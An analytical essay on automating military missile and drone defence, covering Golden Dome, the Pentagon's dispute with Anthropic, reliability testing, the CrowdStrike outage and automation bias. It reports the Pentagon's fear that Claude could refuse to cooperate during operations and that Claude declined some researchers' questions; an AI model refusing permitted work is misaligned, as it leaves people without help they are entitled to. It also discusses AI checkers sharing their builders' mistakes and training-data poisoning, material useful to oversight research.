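Funding is uncertain. On November 16, the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said her office was not concerned about a temporary budget that limits new spending, because Congress had already provided plenty of money (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). A week later, the White House asked Congress for $5 billion and said production could not continue without it (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026). The current funding expires on December 11.

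### Who turns the dial

Guetlein wants the level of automation to be adjustable. In August he said that operators should be able to choose anything "from none to fully automated". In September he said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automatic as the threat accelerated. Golden Dome would therefore start in semi-automatic mode and move towards automatic mode during an attack.

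Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme but object that Guetlein has described a slider without deciding who moves it. Someone has to judge whether the threat has accelerated, and someone has to decide which shots the system may then take alone and which it must refuse. They also ask what happens if an enemy learns what moves the slider.

Their question is especially hard to answer for the 2028 mission. A decapitation attack is a surprise, so there may be no period of rising danger in which to change the setting. If the system is still in the peacetime setting, the crew have to approve each shot in the few minutes available. If software changes the setting when it detects an attack, the change relies on the same detection that a person was supposed to check, so the system is in effect always automatic.

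Major General Mark Piper of NORAD has called for a network that detects threats and responds within milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. At that speed, people could control the system only through rules they had written beforehand.

One such rule could allow automatic fire only when several missiles take off at once. If 300 rockets a year carried satellites into orbit at random times, three would take off within the same five minutes only about once in 800 years. A threshold of three would rarely turn ordinary space launches into targets, and it would permit automatic fire when there were too many missiles for people to handle. But one or two missiles would still have to wait for approval, so an enemy who knew the rule could fire two to avoid triggering it. The rule would also not have prevented automatic fire during NORAD's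 false alarm of 1979, when the displays showed a mass attack.

### Michael's case for low risk

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued in March 2026 that automatic interception in space carries little risk. In his example, the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which can manoeuvre and flies at more than five times the speed of sound. He said a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, but a machine in space would be "just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also asked who could oppose a laser that automatically shot down drones to protect soldiers sleeping on a base. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports both examples.

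In May, Michael told senators that an orbital interceptor would "hopefully" hit such a missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it released decoys, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If that is the deadline, he is right that there is no time for a human check. A reviewer would also have little to add, because their only information would come from the same satellites.

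He can also point to the harm a missed threat would do. An interception could save a city, which retaliation cannot do, while a mistaken shot destroys one rocket. So it can make sense to automate interception but still require a person to order retaliation.

There are also few bystanders, because no airliners fly at that height and no soldiers are near the target. The exceptions are astronauts on their way to orbit and people under the wreckage. A rocket accelerating upwards at 10 m/s² has climbed only about 40 km after 90 seconds, so it is not yet in space. If an interceptor hits it, the debris keeps moving forward, possibly with an intact warhead, and might fall on a third country.

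When Michael refers to "something that's trying to get you", he assumes that the system has already identified the object correctly. This is the weak point of his argument, because identification is the step that failed in the Patriot and Aegis shootings.

### Space launches, debris and other countries' satellites

A rocket carrying a satellite produces the same kind of heat as a missile, and their paths can look alike in the first 90 seconds. If there were 300 space launches a year and one single-missile attack a century, there would be 30,000 harmless launches for every hostile one.

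Suppose shooting down a Chinese space rocket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, and that a missed missile kills 500,000 (M). The harm from a false action (F) is then 100,000 expected deaths, and the threshold F / (F + M) is about 0.17. To raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 30,000 to 0.17, the satellite data would have to be about 6,000 times as likely to come from an attack as from a space launch.

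Sometimes the evidence is that strong. Space rockets usually take off from known sites, and governments usually announce the launches to keep aircraft away, so a launch from a field of missile silos would be much more suspicious. A missile test is harder to distinguish from an attack, because an unarmed test missile looks the same as an armed one. In a crisis, any launch is more likely to be hostile, but shooting one down by mistake is also more dangerous.

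Debris is a smaller problem for boost-phase interception because a cold fragment does not look like a burning engine. It is a bigger problem for interceptors aimed at warheads coasting through space, because debris can be confused with a target. A radar in Oregon once misidentified an old rocket body as a missile. The Space Force wants its orbital interceptors to work against both boosting missiles and coasting warheads.

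In October 2026, a Chinese satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, in the first publicly known attempt at such an interception. It is not known whether the projectile hit. US officials consider the technology a threat to American satellites as well as missiles, and one source called it a "system of many targets", according to The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Chinese and Russian officers have the same reason to worry about American interceptors. Because satellites coast through space, as missiles do for part of their flight, an interceptor might destroy a Russian early-warning satellite by mistake. Russia might then think the United States was blinding it before a nuclear attack.

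A catalogue of known satellites would prevent most such errors, although it might not include a satellite that another had just released. A fault in the control software could be worse, because it could send many interceptors after the wrong objects before anyone understood what was happening.

The shield could also raise the risk even if it doesn't malfunction. A country that doubts its missiles could get through has a reason to build more of them or to launch them sooner. Soviet leaders tried to limit American space-based defences during the START I arms talks (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In a later report, the same office asked how Russia and China might respond to Golden Dome (El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*).

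Michael's laser example is more convincing for some sites than others. The deaths at Tower 22 support his point about sleeping soldiers, but the same laser would need much stricter limits beside an airport.

### The missile question put to Anthropic

Michael developed these examples in a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Claude is a language model, a program that is trained largely on text and can answer questions, analyse documents and write code. Anthropic barred customers from using it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. During contract talks, Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if missiles were flying towards the United States.

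*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025 and gives two accounts of it. People familiar with the administration say Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during a missile attack, while people familiar with Anthropic's view say the company offered an exception for missile defence. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official places the exchange in January 2026 and paraphrases Amodei's answer as, you could call us and we'd work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

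There is no public transcript, but Michael's account supports Anthropic about the exception. He recalled in March that the company had agreed to one for the hypersonic missile and then another for a drone swarm. Amodei could still have suggested a phone call first and offered the exception afterwards. In May, Michael told senators that Anthropic's written terms prevented the military from using Claude to direct interceptions. He may have meant the terms that applied before the offer.

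By March, Michael was complaining that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. The best argument for this is that new threats appear faster than lawyers can amend contracts, and a commander should not discover during an attack that a new use needs a supplier's approval. Elected governments, not companies, are also accountable for defence. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek.

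Anthropic can answer that the missile example does not justify a much broader permission. The two sides agreed about missile defence, so the contract could have allowed it without also allowing a weapon that hunts people in a city. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, makes this kind of exception by exempting local defence from its senior review. The Pentagon can rewrite that directive alone, whereas changing the contract requires Anthropic's consent. But an exception for a whole category, such as defence against munitions already in flight, would have covered many future systems without a new negotiation for each.

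Amodei also argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger troops and civilians. This is a good reason for caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the exception he offered for missile defence. A model too unreliable to choose targets on a battlefield does not become more reliable when the target is a missile. The exception makes sense only if errors in missile defence do less harm or if people would be too slow, which is close to Michael's argument. In the published accounts of the talks, neither man cites a test of Claude on missile data.

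In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude in defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court ruled against one designation on August 27 and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On September 25, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation.

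According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. A refusal during a missile attack could cause a missed threat, but the court did not find that Claude would refuse to help stop a missile. The evidence concerned other tasks, including researchers' questions that Claude had declined to answer, and Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

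Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

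### Language models and the software that guides interceptors

Interceptors steer using their own sensors and specialised guidance software, which makes small corrections many times a second. An interceptor and a missile may approach each other at 10 km/s, so a timing error of a thousandth of a second moves the meeting point by 10 m, enough to miss. A language model that takes even one second to answer is too slow to do this, although the dispute can give the impression that a chatbot would steer the interceptors.

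Other programs track the missiles and assign the interceptors, and they do not need a language model. They solve defined mathematical problems, like the one with three missiles and four interceptors, and engineers can test them against millions of simulated attacks. They can still fail when their data or assumptions are wrong, as Patriot's software did.

A language model could be more useful earlier, for example by summarising intelligence, comparing a launch with public announcements or helping programmers write and check code. Anthropic says the military has used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. Guetlein says Golden Dome uses AI mainly to combine data from many kinds of sensors. He also wants AI to help choose the best weapon for each threat and assess whether the shot worked, but he has not said which of these tasks would involve a language model.

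*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon request for software that could do some of this work by combining radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports. The Pentagon wants it because existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. The software should produce alerts with confidence scores, for people to review or other machines to act on. It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. A warhead travelling at 7 km/s covers 14 km in two seconds, so the software could help choose a target but not guide an interceptor's final approach.

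Telling warheads from decoys is one of the most valuable tasks for such software. A light balloon may cool faster than a heavy warhead, or wobble or reflect radar differently. Suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine balloons, and the software flags 95 per cent of warheads but mistakes 10 per cent of balloons for warheads. The defenders would fire at an average of 1.85 objects instead of ten, with a 5 per cent chance of ignoring the warhead.

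An enemy can make this much harder by putting the warhead inside a balloon like the others. If the sensors detect no difference, the software can't pick out the warhead, and the defenders have to fire at all ten objects or guess. Engineers also have few real examples to train the software on, because countries keep their decoys secret. Software that does well against American test decoys may therefore not do well against Chinese or Russian ones.

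Even so, choosing which objects to shoot at is one of the safer parts of missile defence to automate. Once officers know that an attack is under way, shooting at a decoy balloon wastes an interceptor but does not start a war. A long-range missile coasts for many minutes after its engines stop, so a person could decide whether the launch was an attack and leave the software to choose among the objects. A person does not have time to make that decision if the interceptor has to hit the missile within 90 seconds.

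## Evidence needed before automatic control is widened

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a Golden Dome system worked "flawlessly" in its June 2026 test, but a test without errors shows only that the error rate is probably below some limit, which is high when there are few trials. A system that stops all five targets in a test could still fail to stop 45 per cent of such targets in the long run.

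### How many trials without an error

Let q be the probability that a system fires at a harmless object it encounters. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a false action is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a system commits fewer than one false action in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 trials without a false action. This number is 3 divided by the target rate, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the system commits one false action during testing, they need about 47,000 trials in all.

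Good systems often fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half what the standard allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error.

Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a battery that sees 100,000 harmless aircraft a year would fire at about ten of them. Reducing this to one every ten years requires an error rate of 1 in a million, and demonstrating that rate takes about three million trials in which the system never fires at a harmless aircraft.

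This evidence accumulates slowly in war. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in 20,000. If the coalition had then flown another 41,000 without a Patriot shooting down a friendly aircraft, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate for those flights would have been about 1 in 14,000, which is higher than the rate recorded in 2003. Even if the batteries had not improved at all, there would have been a 14 per cent chance of no such losses in the second set of flights.

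The trials also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Suppose testers fly 100 aircraft past a battery on each of 300 days, and the result depends entirely on that day's weather and radar interference. Their 30,000 passes count as only 300 independent trials, so the upper bound is 1 per cent.

### Live tests and simulations

Missed threats are harder to test than false actions because each trial needs something that behaves like an enemy missile. The US Navy fires such targets at the former destroyer Paul F. Foster, which has no crew and defends itself by remote control. Lynn reports in *GAO found the Navy's uncrewed self-defense test ship* that the ship has not been in dry dock since 2012. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that the Navy had no plan to replace the ship's capabilities. Even at one missile a day, the Navy would need 82 years to complete 30,000 trials.

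The Pentagon has also weakened the office that independently checks its weapons tests. Staff cuts and other changes have affected the office's oversight of 173 weapons programmes, according to Legis1, which cites GAO.

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. A computer can run millions of simulated attacks overnight, include combinations too dangerous to stage, and repeat them all after every software change. GAO has urged the Pentagon to test weapons repeatedly during development, partly with "digital twins", computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's report and partly accepted five.

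A simulation contains only what its programmers thought to put in it. Suppose that one real encounter in 1,000 involves something they left out, and that the system makes a mistake in a tenth of those. Its real error rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if it passes a billion simulated trials. Simulated missile attacks would not have revealed that a Phalanx gun would fire at the falling wreckage of a drone it had just hit, unless somebody had simulated the wreckage.

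Live tests can check the simulation. If engineers use it to predict where a system will fail and the live failures happen there, they have some reason to trust its other predictions. If a live test produces a failure that never appeared in simulation, the number of simulated runs matters much less.

Testers can also connect a system to real sensors but not to its launchers, and record what it would have fired at. A battery near a busy airport might observe 1,000 aircraft a day and collect 30,000 trials in a month without endangering anyone. But most of those aircraft would be airliners with working transponders, flying along published routes. Few or none would be damaged jets returning from a raid, which are harder to identify.

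### Enemies who change tactics

An enemy who studies a defence can look for the cases it handles badly and produce more of them, so earlier test results may become a poor guide to how the defence will perform. Test results for Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighters away from the ground, stay useful for years because terrain does not adapt to the system.

Suppose a system misses 1 per cent of ordinary drones but 60 per cent of drones that fly low along a river valley. If one test drone in 1,000 takes the valley, the system misses about 1.06 per cent overall, which looks excellent. If the enemy discovers the weakness and sends half its drones along the valley, the system misses about 30 per cent. The software is the same and the test was accurate, but the test average no longer applies because the enemy has changed the mix of routes.

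Enemies can also provoke false actions, for example by flying drones close to an air route.

Testers have less time to gather evidence when the enemy changes tactics often. If tactics change every three months, testers need about 330 relevant trials a day to keep the upper bound on the error rate at 1 in 10,000. A better approach is to give a team of skilled attackers full knowledge of the system and ask them to beat it. Their success shows how bad the worst cases are, but it does not give an error rate, because they choose those cases on purpose.

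ARI, an American advocacy group that works on AI policy, argues that the problem is worse for systems built with machine learning. Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, while a machine-learning program derives its own rules from examples. ARI warns that such a program can give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar surroundings, so one trained on overhead images of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany. An enemy may also corrupt the training data or design objects that the software will misidentify. The distinction is useful, but traceable rules can also be wrong. Engineers could read Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile, yet it was broad enough to include a Tornado aircraft.

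### The CrowdStrike update

Defenders usually respond to new tactics by updating their software, and an update can introduce the same fault into every copy at once. On July 19, 2024, a file from the security company CrowdStrike caused more than 8 million Windows computers to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company's Falcon software is itself an automatic defence that watches a computer for signs of an attack and can block it without anyone's approval.

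The file held patterns for Falcon to look for, not program code. CrowdStrike sends these patterns out separately from the program so that it can respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required Falcon to compare 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory past the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so this error stopped the whole computer. That part also loads early each time a computer starts, which is why restarting did not help.

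The mismatch had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike's tests missed it because they used a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read that value. The company released four sets of patterns in March and April that also used the wildcard, and they worked. In July, a new set required a specific value in that field, so Falcon had to read it.

An automatic checker approved the new file because it compared the file with a written definition that specified 21 values, not with the program. The engineers' tool for writing patterns used the same definition, so the checker repeated the mistake. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company relied on its earlier tests, the checker and the previous successful releases.

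Those four releases gave CrowdStrike only four trials, because every computer was running the same program on the same patterns. With no crashes in four trials, the exact upper bound on the crash rate is 53 per cent. The releases must have looked like overwhelming evidence, however. If each had reached 8 million computers, CrowdStrike could have counted 32 million installations without a crash, and the 3/n rule would have put the crash rate below 1 in 10 million.

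CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release, in which a new file goes to a small group of computers first and staff watch the results before sending it to larger groups. If the July file had first gone to 1 per cent of the affected computers, about 80,000 would have crashed, and the company could have withdrawn it before it reached the rest. CrowdStrike also fixed the cause of the crash by changing Falcon so that it no longer reads past the end of the list, and gave customers more control over when they receive updates.

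Staged release would have worked well here because the fault appeared almost at once on every computer. A fault in a missile battery may appear only when a friendly jet descends towards it with a broken transponder. If the army installs an update on three batteries for a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of meeting the conditions that reveal a fault, the trial has only about a 9 per cent chance of finding it. Keeping some batteries on the older version for longer would at least prevent them all from failing together, but those batteries would go without the improvement, possibly during a war.

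### Checkers that share a mistake

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI systems that write and check software, gives a formula for how often a mistake gets past a checker. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a mistake in a particular case, and t the chance that the checker would miss it. The share of cases in which a mistake gets through is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

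The covariance is positive when the builder and the checker do badly on the same cases. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard. The builder makes mistakes in 10 per cent of the hard cases and in none of the others, while the checker misses 90 per cent of mistakes in hard cases and would miss 1 per cent elsewhere. On average, the builder errs in 1 per cent of cases and the checker misses about 10 per cent of mistakes. A manager who assumed that the two failed independently would therefore expect a mistake to get through in 0.1 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 0.9 per cent.

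Using separate teams does not remove the correlation between failures. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 programs written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A vote between several programs, like a vote between sensors that share a bad calibration, therefore gives less protection than a calculation assuming independent errors would show. Ghanem also cites evidence that the errors of different AI models are becoming more alike as the models improve, so a second model may not be a good replacement for a human reviewer.

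People who read the machine's verdict before forming a view, Ghanem adds, are not independent checkers either.

### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. The members of the public came from nine countries. All were 25 or younger and had attended university, so they were similar to the cadets in age and education.

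Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. They also told people either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested.

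In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill in the practice rounds, the figures were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

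The difference between the groups is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but military training may not be the cause. The cadets knew more about AI, and the researchers surveyed them in 2025, three years after the public, when AI tools had become far more common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds is less reliable. Judging by the number of rounds, this figure appears to include people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answer.

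The task also differed from a night shift at a radar console. People identified each aircraft before they saw the advice, which made them more independent of it, and they knew a decision was coming. The experiment could not measure how often the lack of an alarm causes people to miss something, which was the failure at Tower 22. The most important difference was that about half of the advice was wrong, while an operator whose machine errs once in 10,000 cases has much less reason to doubt it.

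The study quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Hawley saw the same complacency in Patriot crews.

These illustrative figures show what can happen to the errors that get through if reviewers become less alert as a machine improves.

| Machine | Errors per 10,000 cases | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
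|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Slightly better | 5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Much better | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

The slightly better machine makes half as many errors, but more of them get past the reviewer. The much better machine is safer than the original even with an inattentive reviewer, although the reviewer prevents only one error in 100,000 cases. Officials who approve automatic fire because "a person is watching" should therefore not assume that the person is as useful as before the upgrade.

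It is difficult to measure what share of a machine's errors a reviewer catches when the machine rarely errs. Armed forces could insert simulated false targets during ordinary shifts and count how many the crew reject. About 100 simulated targets would be enough to estimate the share to within ten percentage points, and the practice might keep the crew alert. But the simulated targets must never reach a launcher or another command post. In 1979, software for simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system.

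### Ten military AI projects

Tests before fielding leave so much uncertain that armed forces need to keep measuring a system once it is in use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of ten Pentagon projects, gives some idea of how well prepared they are to do so. The projects include sensors that would help the crew of the XM30, a future Army vehicle, spot and track enemy drones, according to *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* in the Russian newspaper AiF.

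Seven of the ten officials expected their systems to be monitored continuously after deployment, while the other three did not know whether anyone would monitor them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that four of the ten said none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Those principles encourage real-time monitoring, but they come from a memo and are not binding, as the director of the review told NPR in an interview published by KJZZ.

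Three unsure officials would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random from the Pentagon's 378 or more. The survey also dates from the summer of 2025, when some projects were at an early stage. The answers are still worrying, because a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor a system has probably not decided what to record.

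Central oversight was weak as well. The council where officials share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by October 22.

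In January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some defences, but comparing the risks requires figures for both, and those for imperfect alignment come mainly from monitoring.

### Measured reliability, fixed limits or slower decisions

One approach is to widen automatic control in steps as measured reliability rises. A system might first run without launchers, then fire automatically at one remote site, and then at others. ARI wants developers to show evidence of robustness before the Pentagon awards a contract, and to list known failure modes and suitable uses. This approach rewards good engineering, but it needs more trials than most programmes can run, and new tactics or software can make the results out of date. It also needs a rule for when to narrow automatic control again. One false action in 30,000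 trials raises the upper bound on the false-action rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. Commanders should decide in advance whether that is enough to switch automatic mode off.

Fixed limits on target and place make the evidence much easier to collect. The battery that encounters 100,000 harmless aircraft a year needs three million clean trials to show that it will fire at no more than one every ten years. If it may fire automatically only at very fast objects diving towards it, and ten harmless objects a year fit that description, the same standard allows an error rate of 1 in 100, which takes about 300 clean trials to show. The limits the Red Cross proposes would have a similar effect. They can also reduce the harm from each mistake by keeping automatic fire away from towns and air routes.

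Limits on place are easier to enforce than limits on targets, because a battery's location is much more certain than the identity of the object it is tracking. Faulty data can make a harmless object seem to fit a narrow description, as the false ballistic missile track did in 2003. The trials therefore have to include bad sensor data as well as real aircraft. An enemy who learns the limits can attack just outside them, and commanders will then want to widen them during the war, when they have the least time for testing.

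Others would rather restore real human review and accept the loss of speed. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that passive monitoring is not enough and that people should be more involved when the risk is high. They propose compulsory human checkpoints for actions that would escalate a conflict, and auditable records of each decision. This suits decisions that can wait, but requiring people to be more involved does not give them the time or independent information they need.

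ARI proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Five seconds is enough to notice an obvious mistake, but it does not ensure careful review. Iron Dome's crews had about that long in March 2018, when the system fired at machine-gun bullets. The law would also let commanders waive the rule and would exempt time-critical defences, so it would probably not affect Phalanx or Trophy. It would matter more for slower threats such as drones, unless too many arrived at once for a person to check each one.
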